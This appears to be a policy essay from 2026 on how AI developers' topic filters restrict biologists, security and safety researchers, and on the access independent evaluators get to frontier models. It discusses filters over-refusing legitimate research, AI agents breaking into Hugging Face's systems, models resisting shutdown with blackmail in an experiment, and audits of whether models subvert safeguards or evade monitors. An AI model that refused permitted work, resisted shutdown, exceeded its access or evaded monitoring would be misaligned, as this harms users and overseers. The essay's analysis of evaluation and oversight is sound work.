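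People also disagree about which flags are false positives. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the company did not mean the classifier to block. Anthropic does mean to block dual-use virology, so by this definition blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is correct. The researcher would reasonably call it a false positive, because the question was harmless. Anthropic could reduce its false-positive rate to zero and still send every vaccine researcher to a weaker model.

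### How the filters changed between June and November

The percentages in this table are all Anthropic's own.

| Date in 2026 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June (Fable 5) | Almost all queries blocked | Broad blocks |
| 1 July (Fable 5 returns) | No announced change | New classifier, more false positives |
| 7 August (update) | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No announced change |
| 1 September (Fable 5.1) | August filters kept | About 60% fewer interventions |
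| 9 November (Fable 5.2) | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The reductions in biology blocks are probably large, but multiplying these percentages does not give a reliable estimate of the total. Multiplying them gives 15 blocks after August and 9 in November for every 100 at launch, but Anthropic measured the changes on different products and at different times, and users may have asked different things once they learned what the filters allowed.

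### Biology

In August, Anthropic said its update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, it was clearer about who benefited, saying the new filters triggered 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Example:

Suppose 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from patients, students and doctors, and the other 10 from professional researchers. If an update removes 85 of the first group's fallbacks, the total falls by 85%, but researchers still encounter all 10 of theirs.

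On 27 August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus models. In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most of their research. A biologist can now ask Fable about her own blood test, but for most of her research she needs either an Opus model or admission to the Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic's scheme for vetted biologists.

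How much a researcher loses from restrictions depends on how much better the frontier model is at her work. Protein design is one field with laboratory results. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and are often used as a starting point for drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across the 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic says that on three of the targets, the model's designs bound ten times more strongly than the best entries in public competitions. But for one target, a protein of the Nipah virus, a competition entry that attached at a different site did about as well, according to a footnote.

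A biologist limited to Opus needs to know how it compares with Mythos. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour binder-design test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. She would lose little on this kind of task if she could use Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But the public version has safeguards, and biology requests blocked on Fable go to the older Opus 5. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include scores for the public version or Opus 5, so the loss to an ordinary biologist is unknown.

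Researchers can get some of the benefit of a restricted model without having access to it. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. Anthropic estimates that this cuts computing costs by 30–60% on some large analyses. It planned to publish the changes, which any laboratory could then use.

The strongest complaints from biologists date from Fable 5's first weeks. Mint reported that the immunologist Unutmaz, who could get no answers from the model, called it "a nightmare scenario" that one company could decide which questions people may ask. Anthropic replied that it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" at first. His experience is consistent with the small test above, but it came before the August update, and he is one researcher. The available evidence doesn't show how many biologists tried Fable,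 how many gave up, or what they used instead.

### Cybersecurity

The 60% improvement that Anthropic reported in September mixes two changes. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. In the same announcement, it says that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session, and that part of the reduction came from letting users search for software vulnerabilities, which the older filters had blocked.

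Example:

Suppose the old filters blocked 100 requests a week, of which 40 were searches for vulnerabilities and 60 were ordinary programming blocked by mistake. The new filters block 40 requests a week. If Anthropic now allows all the searches, the remaining blocks are all mistakes, so mistakes have fallen by only a third, from 60 to 40, even though total blocks have fallen by 60%.

Both changes benefit security researchers, but only the second shows that the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which it had tightened in July, so part of the improvement may be a reversal of that tightening. It can't all be, since the Fable 5.1 system card also reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. The card adds that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger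 than those of Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 continued to redirect penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. The effect shows in one programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, again on Anthropic's figures:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 with safeguards | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 with safeguards | 42.0% |

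Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the 5.1-point gap between their scores. That gap is more than half of Mythos 5.1's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5. Fable 5, the restricted model from June, scored lower on this test than the newer and cheaper Opus 5. A programmer still using Fable 5 in September would have been better off with Opus 5, at least on tasks like these.

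Security researchers say the restrictions interfere with the core of their work. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said that asking a model to exploit a bug can be the step that proves the bug is real and worth fixing. He doesn't think anyone can cleanly separate attack from defence in this work. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even in the schemes for vetted users. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards open-weight models such as GLM. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that, outside Anthropic's scheme, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

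These interviews date from July, when the filters were at their tightest and blocked searches for vulnerabilities. The interviewees also gave more than one reason for moving to open-weight models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, found the vetting schemes patronising, but his team still used frontier models to work out how programs function. It used local models to find vulnerabilities and write exploits because it didn't want an undisclosed flaw to leak through a cloud service or end up in training data, so removing every filter would not bring that work back to Claude or ChatGPT. These accounts, and that of Matt Brown, who used GLM 5.3 on a gas monitor, show that some researchers have moved, but not how many.

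A company can also reduce the burden of a restriction by controlling how people use the model. Business customers outside the vetted scheme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests fixes. This helps companies repair their own software but is much less useful to independent researchers who study other people's devices.

### AI safety research

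Safety research can trigger any of Fable's filters. For example, work on AI control, which looks for ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage, often uses simulated attacks, and a cybersecurity classifier may block these as if they were real.

Researchers compared their experiences in an online discussion in mid-2026:

- A researcher on AI control said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for the team, even on Opus 4.8, and that Fable's caused trouble across more of its work.
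- A strategy researcher who mostly reviewed documents and thought through arguments said that Fable blocked this work fairly often over about five days. The biology filter seemed to be responsible for some of the blocks but not all.
- The researcher who had feared silent sabotage said that Fable refused anything involving pretraining, even with toy models, but later admitted to having given up after only a few attempts.
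- A researcher who studied the internals of small models, including GPT-2 and one of their own design, reported no blocks in about two million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure usage).
- Someone who set out to trigger the AI-development filter managed it only when the model mentioned spiking neural networks, a design inspired by nerve cells. The biology filter may have caused that block.

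The participants chose to take part, so their replies can't be used to estimate a block rate. They do suggest that a project's topic is a poor guide to whether the filters will interrupt it. Two people training unusual small models had opposite experiences, and one of them thought something earlier in a long conversation might have set off the filter.

Participants in the discussion also disagreed about how much safeguards matter. The researcher who started it wanted outsiders to have the same models as developers' own staff, and listed five reasons they might not, in this order: models that developers never release, delays before release, safeguards, cost, and custom training. On that view, a safety group loses more when it can't use a model at all than when the model sometimes refuses.

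### What researchers said they needed in 2023

Long before Fable, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied the access that researchers need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They first divided access into five kinds:

- **sampling**, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probability of each possible next word;
- **fine-tuning**;
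- **inspecting** the model's internals;
- **modifying** those internals;
- **background information**, such as training data, earlier snapshots of the model, and related models of other sizes.

They then counted how often published papers in different areas relied on each kind of access, and interviewed AI researchers about what access they would use if they had it.

In interviews, researchers said that access affected which projects they chose. Some had dropped plans to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could run an experiment but not explain the result, because they didn't know how the developer had built or trained the model. Simple sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, but researchers doubted that it would remain so. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be valuable for checking a model's safety, but disagreed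 about how achievable they were.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers tell researchers which model they are using, keep old versions available, and offer output probabilities, fine-tuning and families of related models, at least to trusted people on relevant projects.

The study covers the period of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, when the main obstacle was that developers kept their models' internals private. It is mostly about research on the models themselves. Solaiman and colleagues added in 2025 that formal access may be of little use without money, hardware and skill. The complaints of 2026 involve another problem. A topic filter can interfere with simple sampling, the one kind of access that most researchers already had in 2023. These complaints also come from people who want to use the model for their own research and would gain little from seeing its parameters.

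### What the filters withhold from attackers

A filter can prevent harm only if the model behind it could help someone do harm. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor in biology "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. It also cited the US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment as saying that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats. The assessment supports the claim that dangerous users exist, but the claim that Fable 5 would help them much more than other tools is Anthropic's own.

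Anthropic tested the next model, Mythos 5.1, by having experts try to get dangerous help from it, running automated tests, and pairing PhD-level biologists with AI specialists in an exercise. The company concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its safety policy. Outside reviewers objected that this judgement was based largely on subjective evidence. They also noted that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had sought outside reviews for other risks.

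In cybersecurity, the same test result can show how much a restriction hinders both defenders and attackers. Anthropic had its models look for 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Defenders and attackers who can't use Mythos may both miss those flaws. On another test, of performance in cyber scenarios, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%. Anthropic's comparison gives no score for Fable 5.2 with its filters on, so these tests show what an unfiltered model can do but not how much the filters reduce performance.

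Giving defenders the stronger model first can have a lasting effect. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that his team had used successive Claude models on the Firefox browser, and that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An attacker who gets an equally good model next year will find those bugs already fixed. But early access for large companies does little for a small company that writes its own software. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability held by only 200 organisations barely helps the industry, and that defenders keep pace with attackers only when everyone can check their own code.

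### How well the filters hold

The evidence that Fable's filters stop determined attackers comes from Anthropic and from testers it engaged. Before launch, the company reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that the classifier it added in July blocked the technique that led to the US export controls in over 99% of cases. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

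The 99% figure is the share of attempts that the filter stops, not the share of attackers. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because similar attempts tend to fail together and a long run of blocked requests may get the account closed. Account monitoring therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy. The figure also covers only one known technique, and testing can't rule out that someone will find another.

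### Known cases of misuse

The most direct evidence of what restrictions prevent is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes several of these cases.

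In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can contribute to vaccines. Anthropic was more suspicious because the application presented the researchers as civilians, although a military institute would do the work.

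In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models. The weaker models helped mainly with data analysis and study design, and by Anthropic's own estimate they gave only limited uplift. This is close to what a fallback is supposed to achieve, but the weaker models still helped with work that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to ban the account.

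*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company chose these cases as its most notable and novel, and did not present them as typical. We therefore can't tell from them how common such requests are, which we would need to know for the base-rate calculation. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the findings also met some scepticism.

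The cases provide little evidence about Fable's own filters. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, only one of them involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was a campaign to copy a model's capabilities. The stricter safeguards may have kept such users away, or the models may have been too new, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

### A randomised trial with 153 participants

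Experiments can measure uplift more directly than individual cases can. A randomised trial reported in 2026 assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory biology with or without help from AI models. It found no sign that the models made novices more likely to succeed, as 5.2% of those with AI help completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages amount to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the result is compatible with AI help nearly doubling the success rate and doesn't show that it is useless.

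The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Fable 5. They were also novices, whereas Anthropic worries about sophisticated actors who can disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research. Someone with laboratory skills might gain more from a model because she can carry out its suggestions, or less because she already knows most of them. The trial also didn't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones. It gives some reason to doubt claims that older models help novices a lot, but it can't show whether Fable's biology filters prevent enough harm to justify restricting researchers.

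### Harm that moves to other models

Blocking a request prevents harm only to the extent that the person can't get equally good help elsewhere. In the chikungunya case, the request reached Claude through an intermediary platform that sent refused prompts on to other companies' more permissive models, so the applicant may still have got help with the grant application after the classifier blocked the request. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access.

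The earlier calculation can include this. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter stops, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. Let c be the loss from each harmless request it flags, H the harm that a successful harmful request would do, and d the share of that harm that happens anyway because people turn to other tools. The filter does more good than damage when

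p × s × (1 − d) × H > (1 − p) × f × c.

With the rates from the base-rate example and a loss of one task for each false flag, the harm from one harmful request must exceed these amounts:

| Share of harm that happens anyway | Harm needed to justify the filter |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 200 tasks |
| 50% | About 400 tasks |
| 90% | About 2,000 tasks |
| 99% | About 20,000 tasks |

Even the last row would justify a filter against a plausible route to a biological weapon. But a filter might do more harm than it prevents if it targets a cyberattack that an open-weight model could assist almost as well. Anthropic made a similar argument against the government in June, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws.

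Nobody has published a reliable value for d. It depends on whether attackers have the skill and hardware to run open-weight models, and on how far those models lag behind, which changes with each release. d is probably lower for work that needs the very best model. Outsiders also don't know the harmful share p, and estimates of H for a biological attack are little more than guesses. Researchers have described lost hours and abandoned projects, but the published figures only count blocks, and a block may delay a researcher by a few seconds or end a whole line of research.

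Developers also lose the ability to monitor users who move to open-weight models. Anthropic could investigate the bird flu researcher because the conversations took place on its own systems. If the researcher had run an open-weight model on a private computer, no company would have seen the messages. Similarly, a developer that monitors its own traffic would not notice if the security researchers who have moved to GLM for harmless reasons changed what they were working on.

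## Whether limited access is enough for an independent evaluator

An independent evaluator is an outside group that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. When a restricted model gives a biologist a weak answer, the harm is mostly to her own project, but governments, customers and journalists rely on what an evaluator publishes. Few of them know how much the evaluator could see, so it can learn something from limited access and still leave the public worse informed than if it had not done the evaluation.

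Example:

Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous tendency. A thorough evaluation finds it in 90% of the models that have it, a shallow evaluation finds it in 20% of them, and neither raises false alarms. When the evaluation finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is:

- about 1% after a thorough evaluation (0.01 ÷ 0.91);
- about 8% after a shallow one (0.08 ÷ 0.98).

A regulator that allows a release only when the risk is below 5% would block the model if nobody had evaluated it, and should still block it after a shallow evaluation. But if the regulator mistakes the shallow evaluation for a thorough one, it will allow the release of a model with an 8% chance of being dangerous.

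This mistake is called false assurance. By Good's theorem, the evaluator benefits from testing the model because it knows how thorough its tests were. The regulator doesn't know this, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it benefits too.

An evaluator needs much less access to show that a model has a problem than to show that it has none. For example, a tester who watches a model switch off its own monitoring has shown that the model can do so, regardless of what the developer withheld from her.

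### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into model access, information about the model, and time. It sorts model access by depth.

| Model access | What the evaluator can do | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
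| None before release | Test the public version | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | What the model could do without them, or whether the release was safe |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | That a dangerous ability exists, if prompts bring it out | That a hidden ability is absent |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model, and see the probabilities of its words and some internal activity | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do | What only full access to the internals would reveal |
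| White-box | Inspect and change the internals, train with its own objective, and test the classifiers separately | The most accurate estimate of the risk | That the model is safe in every situation |

Evaluators with black-box access can still test a model without topic restrictions. The developer can give them a version of the model without refusal training or switch off its classifiers, which helps them tell whether the model can't do something or is refusing to.

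Black-box testing is weak because nobody can try every prompt. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In 2024, Stephen Casper, who also worked on the 2026 paper, and other colleagues argued that query access alone was too little for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

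The second part, information, covers four subjects. The table shows the least and the most that a developer might disclose about each.

| Subject | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which topics the company left out, and which dual-use topics it included | Detailed composition, filtering methods and controlled searches |
| Deployment | The standing instructions and the tools the model can use | The design of the software around the model |
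| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them | Direct access to the classifiers and the safety training data |

With minimal information, an evaluator can put its own results in context but can't check the developer's. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not tell from this whether the internal tests were any good. With full reports of those tests, it could have seen whether the company had tested the model only with safeguards on, which can make a system look less dangerous than it is.

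Limited time restricts what evaluators can do with the access they have. In one to three weeks, they can use existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. In 2025, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, so the findings apply to a version it never releases.

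### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. It is much vaguer about access. Appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", none of which the Code describes concretely.

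The paper proposes an access level for each phrase.

| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

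These matches are the paper's own interpretation. If they are right, a developer could offer query access with minimal information and call it appropriate. This would be reasonable for a small update, but the public would learn little from it about a model much more capable than its predecessors.

Developers have reasons to offer less than AL3. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it sees, and leaked details of a classifier's weak points would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies can accidentally carry know-how between them. The paper argues that companies can reduce these risks with on-site work, temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. But the company has to set these up, and smaller teams may lack the staff or experience to do so.

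The three levels are designed for testing what a model can do. They are less suited to an audit of the developer's conduct, because such an audit depends on incident records, internal messages and conversations with staff.

### OpenAI's pledge and the November agreements

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first, and six in total after further invitations. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report had much worse judgement than human researchers.

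Anthropic then proposed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms for access.

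OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It calls them embedded assessors because they work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI's stated reason for the programme, quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is that public reports from independent assessments give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk. OpenAI also said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed in September.

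The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training versions, data, monitoring records and staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Queries to training versions, plus training and monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
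| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and staff | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly intended for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Within the chosen run, METR would set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. METR had written in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

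In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation said that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They would examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

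Apollo's terms on staff contact, missing information and publication determine how much its reports can tell the public.

Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

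OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may not do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

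In return, Apollo has what it calls meta-transparency rights. It can tell the public what conditions it worked under, which questions it could not assess, how redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

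Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was backing away from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise", according to Head Topics' copy of the radio report. The three aren't neutral, having just lost their jobs, but they knew first-hand how the company dealt with evaluators. OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information during outside safety work, which may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

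### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Nightingale argued in a memo that this was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

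Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision while talks were ongoing. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the company had acted on safety as well as talked about it. According to the Arabic-language news site Elbadil, a member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the "one part" was the entire training run of an upcoming frontier model.

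OpenAI had answered the broader criticism in November. A spokesperson said no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and request a formal statement about anything they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside evaluators, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company had also described the agreements as a first phase.

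Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI had said that Apollo would work in two stages, and Apollo planned to cover training in its first report and the other three claims in its second. If Chen meant that one training run was only the first stage, the limit is temporary. If Meinke is right that one run was the full scope, Apollo has little or no evidence for some of the claims. Even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised access to more than one model ("selected public and unreleased models"), so one run would fall short of the announcement unless Apollo could compare it with other models.

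### How Anthropic's terms compare

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all the evidence about its safety work because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Evaluators need expertise and independence for this, and Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company they assess.

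According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

This table separates what evaluators can see from what they can tell the public. It includes a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, ran at OpenAI in July and August 2026.

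| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Two reports, with an account of limits and redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Tools comparable to those of risk assessors | Reports without prior approval, and comments on redactions |
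| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for narrow reviews | Results that Anthropic permits it to publish |

According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report in the summer pilot, while the public got a summary. So an evaluator can see a great deal and still be unable to inform anyone else. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and has less freedom to publish than Apollo has at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, and METR is the only one in the top tier.

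Anthropic may ask METR for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. These terms are much better than Apollo's, but they don't solve the problem of capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they would have to read everything an employee sees. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of inspectors, with decades of established procedure.

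### When a government stands between the evaluator and the model

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, usually tests models before their release. In September 2026 it reportedly lost that access to three models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly was relaying a Politico report based on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to his request for confirmation.

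A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A government may reasonably want to see a dangerous capability before foreign partners do. But if the government's review lasts beyond the launch, the institute has no special access before release. It can test the public version like any other customer, but its findings will come too late to affect the launch decision, and safeguards may hide what the model can do.

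This restriction is unlikely to cause false assurance, because the institute has no pre-release finding for anyone to misread, but it does leave the public with less information. The risk of false assurance would return if a company described its model as externally tested and readers assumed the usual institutes had taken part.

### Reasons to accept limited access

The simplest reason for an evaluator to accept limited access is that it may find problems. In the summer pilot, two researchers working for three weeks found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, but nobody outside the company would have known to ask about them if METR and Redwood had refused the terms.

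An early agreement can also set a precedent. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations, and Apollo's later agreement allowed it to discuss redactions. The timing doesn't show that the pilot led to Apollo's terms, especially as Anthropic had announced better terms for METR in the meantime. Further access may follow. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, with more models and more information on how test results influence releases.

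thezvi supports accepting the November terms as a first step, while insisting that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo seems to have taken a similar view. It called the pilot an ambitious first step, although EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had also said the terms fell below its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

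An evaluator's refusal has less effect if the developer can find another evaluator. If the careful ones all decline, the developer might choose one that asks for less access and publishes fewer caveats.

### Reasons to refuse

The main reason for an evaluator to refuse limited access is that it can give false assurance. A developer can point to the evaluator's presence long before any findings appear. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight because the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. According to Faisal, OpenAI also argued that the industry can stay safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. Lawmakers who accept this argument would be relying on Apollo's access as well as its skill.

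Refusing limited access may also get the evaluator better terms, because the developer wants the credibility that the evaluator's name brings. The developer gets much of that credibility as soon as it announces the partnership, so the evaluator probably has the most influence before signing.

Apollo's dispute suggests that an evaluator keeps some influence afterwards. Meinke could describe the problem publicly while talks continued, and several news outlets covered it. Chen complained that Meinke was trying to influence a decision, which implies that OpenAI thought his statement might have an effect. The summer pilot's terms would probably have allowed an evaluator to say much less.

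### Whether meta-transparency prevents false assurance

Meta-transparency addresses the mistake in the opening example. A regulator who knows that an evaluation was shallow can estimate the remaining risk at 8% and hold the model back, having gained a little information and lost nothing. If every reader understood the limits of every report, the false-assurance argument for refusing would mostly disappear.

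Many readers never learn about an evaluation's limits. In May 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude and other models tried to avoid a planned shutdown, in some cases by threatening blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and had tried repeatedly. The finding was even mentioned in Congress. Leaving out that caveat made a model seem more dangerous, but a caveat about limited access can be left out just as easily, making a model seem safer.

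An evaluator with limited access can make its findings harder to misquote by stating the limit in the same sentence as the result. For example, it can write "We found no subversion in the one training run we examined" instead of writing "We found no subversion" and explaining the limit many pages later.

Meta-transparency also covers only the limits that the evaluator knows about.

Example:

Suppose a developer holds 50 relevant sets of records, but an evaluator knows about only 20 of them. It requests those 20 and receives 18. The evaluator can truthfully report that the developer refused 2 of its 20 requests, which would suggest nearly full access even though it has seen only 36% of the relevant sets.

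Talking freely with staff is valuable partly because it can show an assessor what to request. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who can talk only to approved people and can't read internal messages may not know what to request, and the right to report refusals doesn't help with requests the assessor never makes.

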